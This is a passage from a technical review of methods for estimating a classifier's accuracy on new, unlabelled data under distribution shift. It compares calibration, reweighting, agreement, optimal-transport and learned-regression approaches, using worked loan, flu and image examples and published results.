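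They tested this with simulated confidences, marking each prediction right with probability equal to its confidence. The simulated model was therefore calibrated by construction, even after a shift that lowered its accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. Average confidence fell with accuracy, and the 95% Poisson binomial intervals contained the true batch accuracy about 95% of the time. These results confirm the mathematics, but they depend on the model staying calibrated after the shift, which is doubtful in practice.

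Calibrated confidences can also be used to estimate scores other than accuracy. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many predictions of each class are right and wrong, then computes the score from these counts. Suppose a model flags 100 of 500 loans as likely defaults, with an average default probability of 0.7, and passes the other 400, with an average of 0.1. The model is expected to catch 70 defaults, miss 40, and correctly pass 360 loans. Its estimated accuracy is (70 + 360)/500, or 86%, but its estimated recall, the share of all defaults that it catches, is 70/110, or 64%.

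"Learned Prediction Intervals for Model Performance" tests the method on eight public tabular datasets, drawing 1,000 batches of 500 cases from each. Under source conditions, the accuracy estimates were off by less than half a percentage point on average. Under real shifts, the average error was between 0.05 and 6.2 points on seven of the datasets. On the eighth, ASSISTments, which comes from an online tutoring system, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%. The method still estimated about 90%, an error of 31.6 points.

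Across the datasets, the error in estimated accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's calibration error. Kivimäki and colleagues conclude that estimating performance reduces to keeping calibration error small. But checking calibration on a new batch requires labels, so a user cannot tell from the confidences alone whether the batch is like the first seven datasets or the eighth.

### Reweighting to the new inputs

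Calibration can fail even under pure covariate shift. In the earlier loan example, the model gave every applicant a 0.8 chance of repaying, although all salaried applicants repaid and only 60% of self-employed applicants did. When the self-employed share rose from 50% to 80%, accuracy fell to 68% but average confidence stayed at 80%.

Reweighting can correct this. Each source case receives the weight

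$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $q(x)$ is how common such an input is in production and $p(x)$ how common it is in the source data. Self-employed applicants get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and salaried ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted repayment rate among source cases is 0.5 × 1.6 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 100% = 68%, which is the right answer. The method PAPE, from Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, uses such weights to recalibrate the confidences for the production batch before averaging them. An older and simpler version takes the weighted average of the right-or-wrong results on source data.

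With dozens of features, nobody knows $p(x)$ and $q(x)$. The usual solution is to train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from production inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability $c$ of coming from production, that input's weight is $c/(1-c)$.

Reweighting cannot help with a kind of applicant that never occurs in the source data, because there are no examples to weight. Large weights also reduce the effective sample size. In the two-bin example, where the weights are 0.5 and 3, the standard formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$ gives 1,000 labelled source loans an effective sample size of about 500. Leest and colleagues capped their weights at 5, which limits this reduction but can leave part of a large shift uncorrected.

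### Thresholds, differences and agreement

Several earlier methods try to avoid depending on exact calibration. One is average thresholded confidence, which Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error rate, then estimates accuracy as the share of production cases above it.

In the two-bin example the source error rate is 12.2%, so the threshold falls inside the low-confidence bin, with 61% of that bin's cases below it. This bin holds 60% of the production batch. If the scores within it are spread as before, 36.6% of all cases fall below the threshold, and the estimated accuracy is 63.4%. That is 8 points too low if the bin rates still hold. Kivimäki and colleagues found the same bias in their simulation, where the threshold method underestimated accuracy as the shift grew. But if the model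 is right on only 40% of the low-confidence loans, the estimate is one point from the true accuracy, because the method's underestimate offsets the model's drop in accuracy on those loans. Image networks tend to become overconfident under shift, which may be why this method has often beaten average confidence on images.

In 2021, Devin Guillory and colleagues proposed using differences in confidence. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the drop in average confidence from the source accuracy. Suppose the model's confidences are 0.98 and 0.65 for the two bins, where the true rates are 96% and 55%. Average confidence is 91.4% on source data and 78.2% on the production batch, a drop of 13.2 points. The estimate is 87.8% − 13.2 points = 74.6%, which is closer to the true 71.4% than the raw 78.2% is. The correction removes the overconfidence the model already had on source data. It changes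 nothing if the model was calibrated on that data, and it makes the estimate worse if an overconfident model becomes underconfident. Guillory and colleagues also proposed a fuller version, a regression trained on artificially corrupted data, which belongs with the estimators trained on simulated shifts.

Agreement methods use a second model with the same design and training data but a separate training run. They estimate the error rate as the share of cases on which the two models disagree. Suppose 80% of all such models would predict repayment for a certain kind of applicant, and 80% of these applicants do repay. Two models then disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these applicants, and each is wrong on 32% of them. The estimate can be too low when models share a mistake. If every copy predicts repayment for a group in which only 60% repay, disagreement is zero but the error rate is 40%. Zang,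 Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that agreement can overstate accuracy because copies trained in the same way may fail in the same way.

### Recent comparisons

Two newer approaches use information that the base model's confidences lack. The first uses the proportion of each class in the source data. Suppose 30% of the cells that a radar scans have historically contained a target, and a detector now finds targets in only 5% of them. If the true proportion is still 30%, at least a quarter of the detector's answers are wrong, however confident it is. Zang and colleagues measure this mismatch with optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. They match the detector's output probabilities to the source class labels as closely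 as the proportions allow, and use the remaining distance as the estimated error rate. A second version of the method counts the matches whose distance exceeds a threshold set on source data.

The other approach uses an outside model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, which uses CLIP, a general model trained on captioned images. FRAP rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble the base model's as closely as possible, mixes the two sets of predictions with more weight on the more confident one, and scores how well the base model agrees with the mixture. A threshold set on source data turns these scores into an error rate.

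Both groups compared their methods with older ones. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Method | 18 image test sets (Li and colleagues) | Two-class radar detection (Zang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 32.2 |
| Confidence difference | 12.7 | 31.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 8.5 | 27.1 |
| Reweighting by confidence | 13.8 | 32.0 |
| Agreement of two models | 14.9 | not tested |
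| Matching to source class proportions, with a threshold | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Outside model (FRAP) | 6.5 | not tested |

The radar errors are so large partly because Zang and colleagues gave each range of true error rates equal weight, so rare severe failures count as much as common mild ones. They trained each detector on one recording of the sea and tested it on 70 others. Where the detectors failed badly, their confidence often stayed high, and so did the accuracy estimates based on it.

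Class matching assumes, as Zang and colleagues state, that class proportions hardly change. If the share of patients with flu rises from 10% to 30% in winter, a perfectly accurate and fully confident classifier would predict flu for 30% of patients, and the first version of class matching would count the extra 20 percentage points as errors. The estimate can still be wrong when proportions are stable, because a detector that mistakes as many targets for empty cells as empty cells for targets still predicts the right proportions.

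FRAP had the lowest average error on the image sets but was best on only six of the 18. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its error was 2.1 points, against 7.0 for the best older method. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.4 points, against 2.0 for average confidence. When Li and colleagues replaced the outside model, CLIP, with random predictions, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than the plain confidence threshold. Much of FRAP's advantage over average confidence therefore seems to come from its threshold, with CLIP contributing the remaining 1.6 points or so.

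The reweighting in the radar comparison is weaker than the kind described above because it groups cases only by the detector's confidence. In the loan example, it would miss the rise in self-employed applicants, who all receive the same score. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against methods that weight by the inputs.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Without further assumptions, unlabelled data do not determine a model's accuracy, so no ranking of estimation methods can be final. The joint probability of an input and its label is $q(x)\,q(y \mid x)$, and unlabelled data provide information only about $q(x)$. The accuracy also depends on $q(y \mid x)$, which can change while the inputs stay the same.

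Take the lender's 500 loans again and imagine two worlds. In world A the model is right on 55% of low-confidence loans, and its accuracy is 71.4%. In world B it is right on 40% of them, and its accuracy is 62.4%. The source data, the base model and the 500 applications are identical in both. Any monitor that works from these must therefore give the same estimate $m$ in both worlds, and

$$\max\big(|m - 71.4|,\ |m - 62.4|\big) \ge \frac{71.4 - 62.4}{2} = 4.5.$$

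Any method is wrong by at least 4.5 points in one of the two worlds. More applications wouldn't help, because each one would look the same in both worlds. An interval that contains the true value with 90% probability in each world must contain both values at least 80% of the time, and when it does, it is at least 9 points wide.

With no restrictions on the labels, the two worlds can differ much more in accuracy. In one, every label matches the model's prediction, and in the other none does, so accuracy is either 100% or 0%. The best an estimator can do is estimate 50% and be off by 50 points. Kivimäki and colleagues call the problem under concept shift "fundamentally unidentifiable", and *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) likewise states that estimation without labels becomes feasible only with additional constraints.

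The most common constraint is covariate shift, where the labels for a given input have the same distribution as before. If this holds and every kind of production input also occurs in the source data, the reweighted source accuracy equals the production accuracy, so World B is impossible.

Under label shift, accuracy can instead be estimated from how often the classifier predicts each class. Suppose a flu classifier flags 80% of patients with flu and 10% of the others, and these rates stay fixed. If it now flags 31% of all patients, the share with flu, $\pi$, must satisfy $0.8\pi + 0.1(1 - \pi) = 0.31$, so $\pi$ is 30%. The classifier is right for 80% of patients with flu and 90% of the others, so its accuracy is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 90% = 87%.

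*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) gives conditions under which accuracy is identifiable when the labels and a few features shift together. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) addresses covariate shifts that affect only a few features. With linear base models, its method detected changes in performance with a power of 0.85, compared with about 0.14 for competing methods.

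Unlabelled data can disprove some of these assumptions but never confirm them. Without repayment data, for example, a lender can see that a new kind of applicant has appeared but not whether familiar applicants still repay as they used to.

### What concept shift does to each method

Every method above computes its estimate from the inputs and old labels, so under a pure concept shift the estimate does not change, apart from sampling noise.

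| Method | Main assumption | Under pure concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model is calibrated on the new batch | The old probabilities have the same average |
| Reweighting by inputs | The same input has the same chance of each label | All weights are about 1, and the estimate is the source accuracy |
| Confidence threshold | The share of low scores still matches the error rate | The same share falls below the threshold |
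| Confidence difference | The model is as overconfident as before | The difference is zero, and the estimate is the source accuracy |
| Agreement | The models don't share their mistakes | Both models learned the old labels and agree as often as before |
| Class matching | Class proportions are stable | The predicted proportions are the same |
| Outside model | Its answers are reliable for the new batch | It gives the same answers to the same kinds of input |

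Real changes are often mixed, and a monitor may then detect part of the drop in accuracy. If a recession brings in more low-confidence applicants and makes them harder to judge, accuracy falls from 87.8% to 62.4%. Averaging the bin rates detects 16 points of that 25-point drop, which may well be enough to prompt someone to investigate.

### Population changes mixed with data faults

Leest and colleagues studied a change in the population combined with a fault in the data pipeline, a mixture that is common in practice. The music streaming service from the first section gives a real-life example of each. Recorded listening falls in both cases, but subscribers are more likely to cancel only when they have really stopped listening.

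Reweighting was accurate for the real fall in listening but poor for the fault, while optimal transport showed the opposite pattern. The version of optimal transport tested pairs each production case with a similar source case and uses that case's label, which is right when a fault has changed the recorded inputs but not the outcomes. Its estimates of the F1 score were off by an average of 0.05 for the fault and 0.41 for the real change. When both happened at once, reweighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36. Assuming that nothing had changed was more accurate than either, with an error of 0.06.

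Leest and colleagues tell the two causes apart using records the pipeline already keeps, such as whether each attempt to combine two tables succeeded. If the records show that this step failed for half of the production cases, they blank out the affected features in a random half of the labelled source cases. They then reweight the source cases to match the production batch, using only features the fault did not affect, and measure the model's accuracy on the result.

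The method was tested on twelve tabular datasets with simulated faults. When features went missing, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. This improvement depends on knowing which faults have occurred. When four faults occurred at once, the error grew with the number that went unrecognised.

The method cannot provide information that is missing from both the records and the inputs. In a twelve-week trial on the streaming data, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who cancelled almost doubled from the week before. The labels that would have revealed the fall take 37 days to arrive.

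### Gradual change and requests for labels

A shift that builds up slowly produces a series of intermediate batches. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) match each batch to the one before it by optimal transport and carry the source labels forward through the series. A case in the latest batch may trace back to several source cases, and it is then given a mixture of their labels.

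This works if similar inputs in consecutive batches have similar labels. Koebler and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} L_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ limits how far the inputs move in step $i$, and $L_i$ limits how much the labels can change per unit of distance. If each step can add one point of error, the limit after 20 steps is 20 points.

In one test, Koebler and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by 180 degrees over 20 steps. Their method's accuracy estimates were off by 9.9 points on average, against 21.9 for matching the latest batch directly to the source data and 49.3 for average confidence. In another test, they trained a network on yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934 and followed its accuracy on later portraits up to 2013. Its accuracy dropped sharply after 1966 and partly recovered by 1996. They suggest hairstyles as one reason, since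 young men around 1980 wore their hair much as young women had around 1930. Their method was the only one to follow the drop, but it needed new labels to follow the recovery.

When a case leads back to source cases with conflicting labels, its estimated error is uncertain. The monitor averages this uncertainty over the batch and, once the average standard deviation passes 0.1, automatically requests labels for the most uncertain half. This limit is strict, because the standard deviation is already about 0.1 for a case that the model gets right with 99% probability.

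On artificial two-dimensional data with 100 steps, the monitor made 10 to 15 requests, compared with 19 to 35 when it chose the cases at random or by their expected loss. On the hardest of these datasets, labels reduced the average error from about 29 points to 3. But half a batch is a lot to label, and the uncertainty rises only when the inherited labels conflict. If applicants look the same as before but default more often, they still inherit consistent old labels from the source cases, so the uncertainty stays low and the monitor doesn't request new labels.

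### What a few labels can do

Labels from the production batch are the only direct evidence about a concept shift, and even a small number can be useful. Suppose the model's true accuracy on the lender's batch is 62.4% and someone can obtain 100 labels. A random sample gives a 95% margin of about 9.5 points, slightly too wide to rule out the 71.4% estimated from the bins. If all 100 labels go to low-confidence loans, and the model is right on 40 of them, the estimate for the batch is 62.4% with a margin of 5.8 points, which rules out 71.4%. However, this estimate still assumes that the model is right on 96% of the high-confidence loans, none of which have been checked.

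When several models do the same task, unlabelled cases can help estimate their accuracy from a small number of labels. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, assume that the models' scores form a different pattern for each class. The many unlabelled cases help to estimate these patterns, and the few labelled ones show which pattern belongs to which class. They then compute the probability of each label for every unlabelled case, draw labels with those probabilities, and evaluate the models against the drawn labels.

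With 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, their estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled cases alone. The tests covered hospital records, online comments, molecules and text. The labelled cases must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, so a lender would need outcomes for some of its current loans and could not use its 2013 loans instead.

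## Learning accuracy estimates from simulated shifts

Developers can train a performance predictor on examples instead of fixing a formula for accuracy in advance. They alter a labelled dataset in many ways and measure the base model's accuracy on each altered copy. A regression model then learns to predict these accuracies from a summary of each copy that doesn't use the labels, so each copy of the dataset serves as one training example.

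In the earlier two-bin example, when a loan moves from the high-confidence bin to the low one, its confidence falls by 33 points (98% to 65%) and its expected accuracy falls by 41 points (96% to 55%). A regression trained on batches with different mixes of the two bins would therefore have a slope of 41/33 = 1.24 points of accuracy per point of confidence. Average confidence was 13.2 points lower on the production batch than on source data, so the regression would estimate 87.8% − 1.24 × 13.2 points = 71.4%, which is correct. Subtracting the confidence drop without scaling it gave 74.6%.

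### Programmed errors and output percentiles

Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2020), in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data*, designed such a method for engineers who run a classifier without access to its internals, for example through a cloud service. They do not assume covariate shift or label shift. Their method instead needs a program that produces the errors the data are likely to contain. Rukat, Lange and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Data Quality Management for Machine Learning*, outline the procedure, and the Spanish bank BBVA has published an open-source version, *PerformancePredictor*. It works as follows:

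1. Someone who knows the data specifies typical errors, such as missing values, numeric outliers or swapped values.
2. A program applies these errors to held-out labelled data and produces many damaged copies. The labels stay the same.
3. The base model makes predictions for each copy, and the program computes its true accuracy from the labels.
4. The program summarises the output probabilities for each copy by their percentiles. BBVA's version takes every fifth percentile from 0 to 100.
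5. A regression model learns to predict accuracy from the percentiles. BBVA uses a random forest of 15 trees.
6. In production, the regression model estimates accuracy from the percentiles of each new batch, and the system raises an alarm if the estimate is below a set threshold.

Suppose developers blank out the income field for a growing share of their test loans, with these results:

| Incomes blanked | 20th percentile of confidence | Accuracy |
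|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 88% |
| 20% | 0.70 | 84% |
| 40% | 0.65 | 80% |
| 60% | 0.60 | 76% |

If the 20th percentile is 0.68 for next week's applications, a straight line through these points gives an estimated accuracy of 82.4%. With an alarm threshold of 80%, the system would not raise an alarm. It would raise one if the percentile were 0.64, because the estimate would then be 79.2%.

Using outputs rather than inputs avoids some false alarms. If the model ignores a feature, a change in that feature does not affect its outputs, but it might still trigger a monitor that compares inputs. The disadvantage, as Rukat and colleagues acknowledge, is that the estimate does not show which data points or properties caused a drop in performance.

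Damaging inputs while keeping their labels also changes how the inputs relate to the labels, so these copies are not pure covariate shifts. This can help with data faults such as the one in the music streaming example, where reweighting did badly. A regression trained on copies with listening times set to zero could learn to predict the right accuracy, but it could not distinguish the fault from a real fall in listening that produced the same outputs.

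### Errors that nobody programmed

*Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box ML Models* (Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues, 2019), a forerunner of the method, tested two base models on three datasets with four types of error. The accuracy estimates were off by about one percentage point in most cases. The paper left combinations of errors, and error types not seen in training, for future work.

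A year later, Schelter and colleagues found that their method outperformed several baselines even when the data contained errors nobody had specified, though outperforming baselines doesn't guarantee that a method is accurate enough to rely on. Rukat and colleagues add that training on a standard set of common errors is often enough, probably because many faults have similar effects on the outputs. For example, missing incomes and swapped columns may both lower a loan model's confidence, so a regression trained on one fault can give roughly correct estimates for the other.

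Faults that make the model more confident are more dangerous. Suppose a system starts recording incomes in cents, so that every applicant looks a hundred times richer. The model then approves, with great confidence, people it should reject. If the 20th percentile rises to 0.80, the straight line above gives an accuracy of 92%, although the true accuracy has fallen. A random forest's estimates would stay between 76% and 88%, the range of accuracies in its training data.

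BBVA's documentation recommends the method when the type of input change is known in advance, and warns that it cannot detect every fall in performance. The software can also compare the production batch with the source data and add simulated errors that resemble the differences it finds. This makes the simulation more relevant, but only for changes that are visible in the inputs.

### Distances between sets of images

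Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, applied the same idea to images and called the task AutoEval. They made 3,000 altered versions of the test set for a network that reads handwritten digits. Each version had new backgrounds cut from a random photograph and three of six possible changes, such as rotation or altered brightness. They made 1,600 versions of a set of photographs in the same way.

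Their simplest estimator is a straight line from distance to accuracy. They record the values in the base network's last hidden layer for every image and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these values for each set. The Fréchet distance between the source set $s$ and a new set is

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_s - \mu \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_s + \Sigma - 2(\Sigma_s\Sigma)^{1/2}\big).$$

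For a single feature, the distance reduces to $(\mu_s - \mu)^2 + (\sigma_s - \sigma)^2$. If the mean moves from 2 to 5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 3, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13. Across the altered sets, distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91. Deng and Zheng also trained a small neural network that takes as input the distance, the means and a compressed form of the covariances.

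They tested both estimators on five real datasets. The first two contain images of digits, and the other three contain photographs. For comparison, they also estimated accuracy as the share of images on which the base model's confidence exceeded a fixed threshold. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 | Confidence above 0.9 |
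|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
| USPS | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 | 32.9 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 78.6 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 | 81.3 |

The straight line's estimate was almost 14 points too low on Caltech, whose photographs show clear objects against plain backgrounds. These photographs look very different from the busy scenes in the source data but are easy to classify. A large distance therefore does not always mean a large loss of accuracy. The neural network did better, perhaps because its training data contained other sets with plain backgrounds and high accuracy.

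Counting confidences above 0.7 was the most accurate method for photographs but very poor for digits. The neural network was the only method that did reasonably well on all five sets, although five sets is a small number. Deng and Zheng also edited the three photograph sets in ways that the training had not included, such as shearing the images or covering part of them. The neural network had lower errors than the straight line on all nine edited sets, but the edits were still simple alterations by a computer.

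Deng and Zheng acknowledge the method's main limit, which is that the altered sets have to approximate the variation in real data. If a new set contained entirely different classes, the estimator would still output an accuracy, but it would be wrong.

### From simulated to natural shifts

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested whether regressions trained on simulated shifts work on natural ones. Using networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they fitted regressions to artificial corruptions such as blur. They then tested the regressions on other types of corruption, on natural shifts such as sketches and video frames, and on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because a classifier mislabelled them. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

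| Estimator | Other corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume source accuracy | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Regression on Fréchet distance | 3.9 | above 9.2 | above 47.6 |
| Regression on confidence difference | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

The two regressions were equally good on new corruptions, so a test with only simulated data would not have shown a difference between them. On natural shifts, the regression on distance did worse than average confidence, which needs no training, but the regression on confidence difference still worked. Subtracting the confidence difference without any regression gave an error of 7.2 points on natural shifts, so training on simulated examples improved the estimates when the regression used a suitable signal.

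Guillory and colleagues also fitted regressions to the natural shifts and tested them on ImageNet-A. The error of the regression on confidence difference fell from 38.9 to 29.3 points, which is still too large to be useful in practice. The method also helped less for networks trained with artificial corruptions to make them more robust. Guillory and colleagues suspect that the behavior of such networks on corruptions is a misleading guide to their behavior under other shifts.

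Distance measures show a similar weakness on tabular data. *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022) compared estimators trained on simulated changes to ten tabular datasets. Estimators based on shift measures did not generalise to unseen domains, while error predictors gave consistently better estimates. This fits the Caltech result, since an error predictor learns where the base model fails, while a distance only measures how much the data have changed.

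### Estimating the accuracy of a new model

Each of these regressions serves one base model, so a new model needs a new regression. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) designed MetaEvaluator to avoid this. It learns from a pool of reference models and then adapts to a model outside the pool. They tested it on image classification and text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question such as "How many loans defaulted in March?" into a database query.

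MetaEvaluator is a small neural network $g_\theta$ with two inputs:

$$\hat{a} = g_\theta(d, c_m).$$

The shift descriptor $d$ contains three measures of distance between the base model's internal values on its training data and on the new batch. One is the Fréchet distance, another gives more weight to rare examples, and the third responds to movement in particular directions. The context vector $c_m$ represents base model $m$ as a list of 512 numbers. Two models may lose different amounts of accuracy under the same shift, and the context vector lets the network account for this.

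Training alternates between two steps. The training program first holds the shared parameters $\theta$ fixed and adjusts each model's context vector to reduce the error $L_{\text{train}}$ on one part of the data. It then holds the context vectors fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the error $L_{\text{val}}$ on another part:

$$c_m \leftarrow c_m - \alpha \nabla_{c_m} L_{\text{train}}(m), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{val}}.$$

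Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of each step. For a new model, the program creates a new context vector and adjusts only that, in about three steps. This requires first running the new model on labelled synthetic examples to measure its accuracy on them. MetaEvaluator therefore needs labelled data, though not from the production batch. It also needs the model's training data for the descriptor, which is a problem for commercial models whose training data are secret.

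Pham and colleagues generated about 3.4 million text-to-SQL examples and 2.5 million images for an estimated $946. They used image-generation models to change the lighting, materials, camera, background or weather in photographs, rather than just blurring or rotating them. They then drew 30,000 sets of 10,000 examples each from this data.

They tested MetaEvaluator on five language models and five image networks outside the reference pool. They also tested it on five language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, using only their text output. For these, a separate language model converted the text into numbers for the descriptor. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

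| Method | Text-to-SQL | Images | Text output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaEvaluator | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Average over the most similar labelled sets | 9.7 | 9.7 | not tested |
| NL2SQL-BUGS, a detector of faulty queries | 9.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Agreement with specially trained models | not tested | 10.1 | not tested |
| AutoEval | 12.0 | 11.8 | not tested |
| 2019 version of the percentile method | not tested | not tested | 10.9 |
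| Confidence difference | 15.9 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Confidence threshold | 17.7 | 17.5 | 17.9 |

The figure of 10.1 is the mean of that method's five results, though the paper gives the mean as 11.3. The most informative comparison is with the method in the second row, which uses the same descriptors to find similar labelled sets and averages the new model's accuracy on them. Its error is more than twice MetaEvaluator's, so most of MetaEvaluator's advantage comes from what it learned across models and not from the descriptors alone. Adapting the whole network to each model, as MAML does, gave an error of 11.6 points, against 3.3 for the context vector in the same comparison. MetaEvaluator takes one or two minutes per new model, while two rivals that need retraining take about three hours.

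The method's accuracy depends on how well the training material covers the test cases. The average error was 3.1 points when at least three quarters of the tested architectures also occurred in the reference pool, and 7.5 points when less than a quarter did. Reducing the coverage of the synthetic data to a quarter or less raised the error from 3.1 to 6.8 points. These errors are still below those of the best competing methods in the main tests, but a user with an unusual model or unusual data may not get errors as low as the main results.

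Pham and colleagues also aimed to provide calibrated prediction intervals of the form $[\hat{a} - \delta, \hat{a} + \delta]$, but their algorithms output only $\hat{a}$, not $\delta$, and the paper reports no coverage. The 95% ranges in their results, such as 3.41 ± 0.78 points for one language model, are confidence intervals for the average error, not prediction intervals for accuracy. Their "calibration" plot compares estimated with true accuracies, which is a useful check on the estimates but not on intervals.

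### Transfer to unforeseen shifts

A regression trained on simulated shifts can be badly wrong about a shift its developers did not anticipate. How often this happens depends on how closely real shifts resemble the simulated ones, and the evidence is mixed.

The most favourable result comes from *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025). It compared how models trained on photographs of city streets performed under artificial corruptions and under real bad conditions such as fog and darkness, and found a very strong correlation. This supports using simulated corruptions to choose a robust model. Estimating accuracy is harder, because a model that ranks first under both kinds of corruption could still lose 5 points under one and 20 under the other.

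Training on one type of shift can prepare a detector poorly for another. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), detectors trained to recognise corrupted images had an average AUROC of 0.64 on other kinds of shift, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors trained on AI-generated images reached 0.81. These detectors do not estimate accuracy, but the difference suggests that the choice of simulation matters a great deal, and that generated images like those used for MetaEvaluator may work better than simple blurring and noise.

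In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 18 artificial corruptions to individual photographs, then ranked the photographs by the average probability that a classifier still gave to the true class. They then checked which photographs the classifier got wrong after the images had been displayed on a screen or printed, and photographed again. Under mild conditions, the riskiest fifth of the images contained 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print, compared with 58% and 36% when the images were ranked by the classifier's confidence on the originals.

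Under the most extreme print conditions, where average accuracy was below 20%, the ranking was no better than chance (AUROC 0.51), so artificial corruptions were least informative when the classifiers made the most errors. This is only indirect evidence about batch estimates, because the ranking uses true labels and concerns single images. Wei and colleagues used responses to corruptions to predict the performance of whole models, and the benefit depended on the quantity predicted and the baseline.

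Changes in the mix of cases, such as more self-employed people applying for loans, are another difficulty. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of performance predictors for images, included three datasets in which the proportions of different groups change. On each, at most one method had a rank correlation above 0.7 with true accuracy. Such a change can be simulated by resampling whole cases, as Elder and colleagues did to build their drift scenarios, but not by blanking fields or blurring images.

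Developers can rely less on imagined shifts in two ways. Deng and Zheng suggest a separate detector that rejects batches unlike anything in the training material, so the system gives no estimate for them. A lender could also train on its own past quarters once the loans have matured, since each quarter is then a real batch with a known accuracy. Deng and Zheng's straight-line fit worked with as few as 50 sets, but a lender would need more than 12 years to collect 50 quarters.

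## Learning an interval around the estimated accuracy

A performance predictor trained on simulated shifts estimates accuracy on a new batch but not how wrong that estimate may be. Elder and colleagues train an uncertainty model to predict the likely size of the error, using simulated shifts in other datasets. If the performance predictor estimates 84% for a new batch and the uncertainty model outputs 6 points, the interval runs from 78% to 90%.

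### A whole scenario as one training example

To create one training example, Elder and colleagues start with a labelled public dataset and go through these steps:

1. They divide it into a training set, a test set and a production batch, choosing the cases so that the production batch differs from the other two.
2. They train a base model on the training set and a performance predictor on the test set.
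3. They hide the labels of the production batch and estimate the base model's accuracy on it with the performance predictor.
4. They compute the true accuracy $a$ from the labels and record the size of the error, $\delta = |a - p|$, where $p$ is the estimate.

The uncertainty model learns to predict $\delta$ from features of the scenario that require no production labels. The table shows three invented training examples with only two features each.

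| Dataset | Accuracy of a classifier that separates test from production cases | Predicted change in accuracy | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | Target $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 52% | 0 points | 90% | 89% | 1 point |
| Websites | 75% | −3 points | 92% | 89% | 3 points |
| Forest plots | 97% | −8 points | 76% | 64% | 12 points |

In these examples, the estimate is further off when the production batch is easier to tell apart from the test set. A model trained on many such rows would give a wide interval to a batch of loans that looks very different from the lender's test loans.

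The target includes the error caused by the shift and the chance variation in each batch, so the training batches should be about as large as the batches in use. The public datasets contain between 5,000 and 250,000 cases. A lender with batches of 100 loans could get intervals that are too narrow, because at 80% accuracy chance alone produces a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

The target also discards the direction of the error, so every interval is symmetric. All three estimates in the table are too high. If the next estimate is 84% and the predicted error is 12 points, the interval runs from 72% to 96%, although the past errors suggest the true accuracy is below 84%. Elder and colleagues note that a model trained on signed errors could produce asymmetric intervals.

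### Features that exist for every dataset

The uncertainty model's 76 features are summaries that developers can compute for any classification task. The model cannot directly use a loan's interest rate or a forest plot's soil type, because datasets have different columns.

| Source | Number of features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift classifiers | 12 | How accurately they separate test cases from production cases |
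| Proxy models | 22 | How much their confidence differs between the two sets |
| Base model | 14 | How often it predicts each class in the two sets |
| Performance predictor | 25 | The change in accuracy that it predicts |
| Input data | 3 | How far the inputs have moved along their main direction of variation |

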